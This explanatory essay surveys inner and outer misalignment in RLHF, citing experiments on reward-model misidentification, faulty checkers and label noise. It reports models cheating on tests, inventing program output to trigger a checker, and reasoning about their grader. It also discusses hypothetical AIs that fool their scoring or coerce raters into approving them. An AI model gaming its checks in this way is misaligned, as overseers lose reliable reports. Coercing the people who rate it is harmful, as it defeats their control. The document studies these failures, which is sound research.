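In the other kind of failure, inner misalignment, the model doesn't adopt the objective it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard example of an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

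On one definition, an alignment failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it.

| Finding | Was the feedback on the training data bad? |
|---|---|
| Labeller bias | Yes, if the labellers' shared taste differs from what the developers want. |
| Proxy target | Yes. A choice that favours confidence is bad feedback about truth, however carefully the labeller made it. |
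| Annotation artifact | Often not. The sentences with "nobody" in them generally did contradict their captions. |
| Shortcut | Not necessarily. Every photograph of a cow on grass can have the right label. |
| Underspecification | No. The labels can all be right and still leave the question open. |

Only labeller bias and proxy targets are clearly outer failures by this test. Better labellers or a better question can fix an outer failure but not an inner one.

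A bias can have both causes, as the length bonus did in the toy model of shortcuts. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is mainly outer if correcting a few rewards would be enough, and mainly inner if the model tends so strongly towards the behaviour that few changes to the rewards would prevent it.

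People also disagree about what counts as bad feedback. Ten or more full-time alignment researchers took an informal quiz with two stories about an AI system that writes changes to a program. In the first story, people correctly approve only useful changes during training, but after deployment the system forces people to approve useless ones. The second story adds that the system wrote useful changes during training only to win people's trust. Most of the researchers called the first story an outer failure and nearly all called the second an inner one, even though the second only adds detail to the first. If good feedback means rewarding useful work, both are inner failures. If it means rewarding only useful work done for the right reasons, the second is an outer failure and the first is ambiguous.

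One experiment makes the stricter definition more plausible. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a language model write programs under an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every program that cheated, then trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The model became more likely to cheat, even though none of the programs it was trained on did. In about a third of the remaining examples, the model's reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests, and in a fifth it noted that one test was wrong. The model may have learned from that reasoning, which nobody had judged.

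### Two learners in RLHF

RLHF has two learners where a classifier has one, so a generalisation failure in the reward model becomes a wrong objective for the policy.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with three simulated robot tasks. They wrote a true reward function for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, so labeller bias could not affect the data. They trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to train a policy, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

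| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Policy's success rate, learned reward | Policy's success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction when it should have rewarded closeness to the mouth. It therefore gave an even higher score to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

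Policy training had successfully optimised the wrong objective. In the reaching task, the policy that spun its arm uselessly received an average learned reward of 45.0, while the one that usually reached the target received 3.4. The failure is therefore one of inner alignment for the reward model, which generalised badly from correct labels, and one of outer alignment for the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this kind of failure as a fundamental problem of RLHF, one that can persist even with unlimited training data.

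A policy can also generalise badly from a perfect reward, as the coin agent did. RLHF can therefore go wrong in the labels, the reward model or the policy, and a good result at one stage doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Language models probably fail less dramatically than these robots, because the KL penalty keeps them near a policy that already writes sensible text.

### The missing trusted label

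Researchers exposed the best-known dataset biases with labels that were free of them. Anyone can confirm that the animal on the beach is a cow, the grammar of the sentence determines whether the doctor paid the actor, and the hospital recorded diagnoses as well as costs.

A new set of preferences may not provide this kind of check. Suppose labellers choose a confidently stated error over a plainly stated truth 60% of the time, and a developer has similar people label new test pairs of this kind. A reward model that always ranks the error higher will match 60% of the new labels, while one that always ranks the truth higher will match only 40%. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model would therefore keep the one that rewards errors.

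We can't tell which features are spurious until someone states the target. Tien and colleagues define a nuisance variable as one that has no bearing on the true reward. They knew that the robot's joint angles were nuisance variables in the reaching task because they had the reward formula, which depended only on the distance to the goal position and the effort of moving. Nobody has such a formula for good advice. A compliment at the start of a tutor's reply is spurious if the target is a correct explanation but relevant if the target is a lesson the student enjoys, and the same preference data could fit either target.

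Automatic checks don't remove this choice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checks. It points out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the target is the answer, but a checker error if the target is valid reasoning.

Whether a trusted label exists depends on the task, and only roughly on whether the model is a classifier or a reward model. A reward model for arithmetic has one, but a classifier of offensive posts does not, as shown by the disagreements Sap and colleagues found.

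*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much trusted labels can help. The researchers trained language models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make some errors, and replaced it with a correct checker on some of the training steps. Using the correct checker on every tenth step mostly solved the problem when the errors had only made learning stall. When the errors had destroyed the model's performance, every tenth step was not enough, but every second step was. The correct checker cost almost nothing in this experiment, whereas expert labellers would cost a great deal and might not be able to determine the correct label.

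### Responses that adapt to the labellers

Training makes a policy produce more of the responses that people approve of, whereas labelling photographs of cows doesn't change how cows look. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Wentworth, Eli Tyre describes the result as adverse selection, in which training discourages the misrepresentations that labellers catch and reinforces the ones they miss.

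A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, 45% contain an obvious error and 5% contain a subtle one. Labellers approve every right answer and catch 90% of obvious errors but only 10% of subtle ones. After each round, the policy produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they appeared among the approved answers.

| | Right | Obvious error | Subtle error | Share of errors that labellers catch |
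|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 82% |
| After one round | 84.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 91.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 18% |

The answers are far better than before training, but the labellers now catch 18% of errors, even though they are as skilled as before. A developer who had measured their catch rate before training would still believe it was 82%. Further training would reduce subtle errors very slowly. If those errors were more persuasive than right answers, as they were for the policies that learned to convince evaluators, they would become more common.

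Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a checker that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This compares different models, not the same model before and after training. They note that nobody has directly measured how much tests on fixed outputs understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

Tyre concludes that a fixed set of items wouldn't avoid the problem. A policy can't adapt to people who have already finished rating, but it would learn to exploit the reward model trained on their ratings.

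### Does the policy pursue its reward?

The analogy also assumes that a policy ends up pursuing the objective that trained it. Alex Turner disputes this in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He criticises the plan to capture what people want in an objective, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. An AI meant to make diamonds might instead care about a score for how many diamonds its plans seem likely to produce, which would give it a reason to look for plans that fool the scoring. Turner would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds, and he thinks an imperfect training signal could produce one. He compares the signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and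 is not, in general, what the trained agent tries to obtain.

If Turner is right, a flaw in the reward affects a policy only through the responses the policy produces during training. Egashira and colleagues give a clear example. One of their faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and training with it ruined the performance of base models. A model that had already learned to follow instructions was trained on the same flawed objective, but it never wrote the word during training and learned about as well as it would have with a correct checker.

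The most important reply to Turner's objection is that a bias can spread even if the policy doesn't aim for a high score, because the covariance rule doesn't depend on the policy's motives. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case that biased preference data lead to biased responses, but it does count against the further claim that the policy will look for new ways to raise its score.

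Some policies may learn to maximise reward even when the algorithm that trains them has no concept of reward as a goal. A comment on *When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives the example of an agent whose environment sometimes switches without warning. A simple training algorithm can produce a network that estimates the chance of a switch and acts to maximise its expected reward.

Some evidence also comes from large models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Intermediate versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted, without special prompting. Højmark and colleagues take this reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking but consider it a poor way to measure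 it. However, Claude almost never edited its own reward function when Anthropic trained it on a series of tasks meant to lead it towards doing so.

A comment on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* takes a middle position. In this view, the goal of recent models is to "solve the task", even by tampering with tests, and they would not seize control of the reward itself if they could. But what counts as solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so such models could be unsafe for much the same reasons.

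### Are predictable rating errors catastrophic?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, makes the most extreme claim about biased ratings, which is that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised them would kill the people who gave them. In a passage that Tyre and Wentworth discuss, he argues that people who rate AI systems make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best model of their ratings will predict the errors too.

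Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that a small error everywhere would be fine, but a model that is about right in familiar situations and wildly wrong in others is dangerous, because strong optimisation will find the others. For example, a powerful AI that cared about ratings might lock the raters into suits that force them to press "thumbs up". Tyre objects that training would penalise this kind of behaviour. Wentworth replies that an AI that understood its training would know that real raters will give it a bad rating for coercing simulated people, but that it can get a good rating by coercing the real raters.

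As Wentworth points out, Yudkowsky's claim describes only what would happen if an AI optimised hard for ratings. It leaves open whether RLHF produces such an AI, which is the question Turner's objection addresses.

Other critics doubt that the errors would do much harm, because neural networks tolerate a great deal of label noise. They usually cite *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The best network still classified more than 90% of a clean test set correctly. Because random labels are sometimes correct, the correct digit was still the most common label, at 10.9% against 9.9% for each wrong digit. In another test, they made some wrong digits more common than others, and accuracy stayed high until the most common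 wrong digit was nearly as common as the correct one, then fell.

These experiments cover errors that depend on the digit but not on the particular image, and the right label is always at least slightly more common than any other. Shared bias can violate both conditions. Suppose that labellers choose the better answer 80% of the time on nine-tenths of pairs, but on the other tenth they choose a polished falsehood 70% of the time. Overall, 75% of the labels are right. If the errors were spread evenly, a reward model with enough data could rank every pair correctly. With these labels, it would learn to prefer the falsehood in a tenth of pairs. A classifier with that fault would still be 90% accurate, but training a policy on the reward model could make polished falsehoods much more common.

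Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training with different checkers.

| Checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the model added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving because nearly every answer was rewarded. When "python" triggered it, the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

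Some of their results are more reassuring. Checkers that wrongly rejected answers in a particular format mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the model didn't exploit the flaw. Labellers' biases are usually partial too. But tolerance of random error also has limits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model did nearly as well as normal with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

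OpenAI's experiments on weak supervision, which trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, are a closer match for fallible labellers. The strong models often became more accurate than the weaker ones, so they didn't copy every error. But they copied many more when the errors were easy to predict, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

The KL penalty can also be offered in defence of RLHF, since the starting policy learned mostly from ordinary human text, but how much it helps depends on how rare the bad behaviour was to begin with. If the starting policy shows a behaviour with probability $q$, a policy that always shows it can have a divergence as small as $\ln(1/q)$. The divergence of 12.6 in the earlier example would be enough for a policy to always show a behaviour that began in one response out of 300,000. Flattery and empty promises are surely more common than that in internet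 text.

None of these experiments involves a catastrophe. A model that invents Python output is useless, but the invention is easy to notice and can't hurt anyone. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the policy to pursue ratings outside training and to be able to control the people or computers that produce them. There is little evidence for either. Those who are less worried expect developers to find and correct failures as they appear, as they have mostly done so far, but this works only for failures that people can see.
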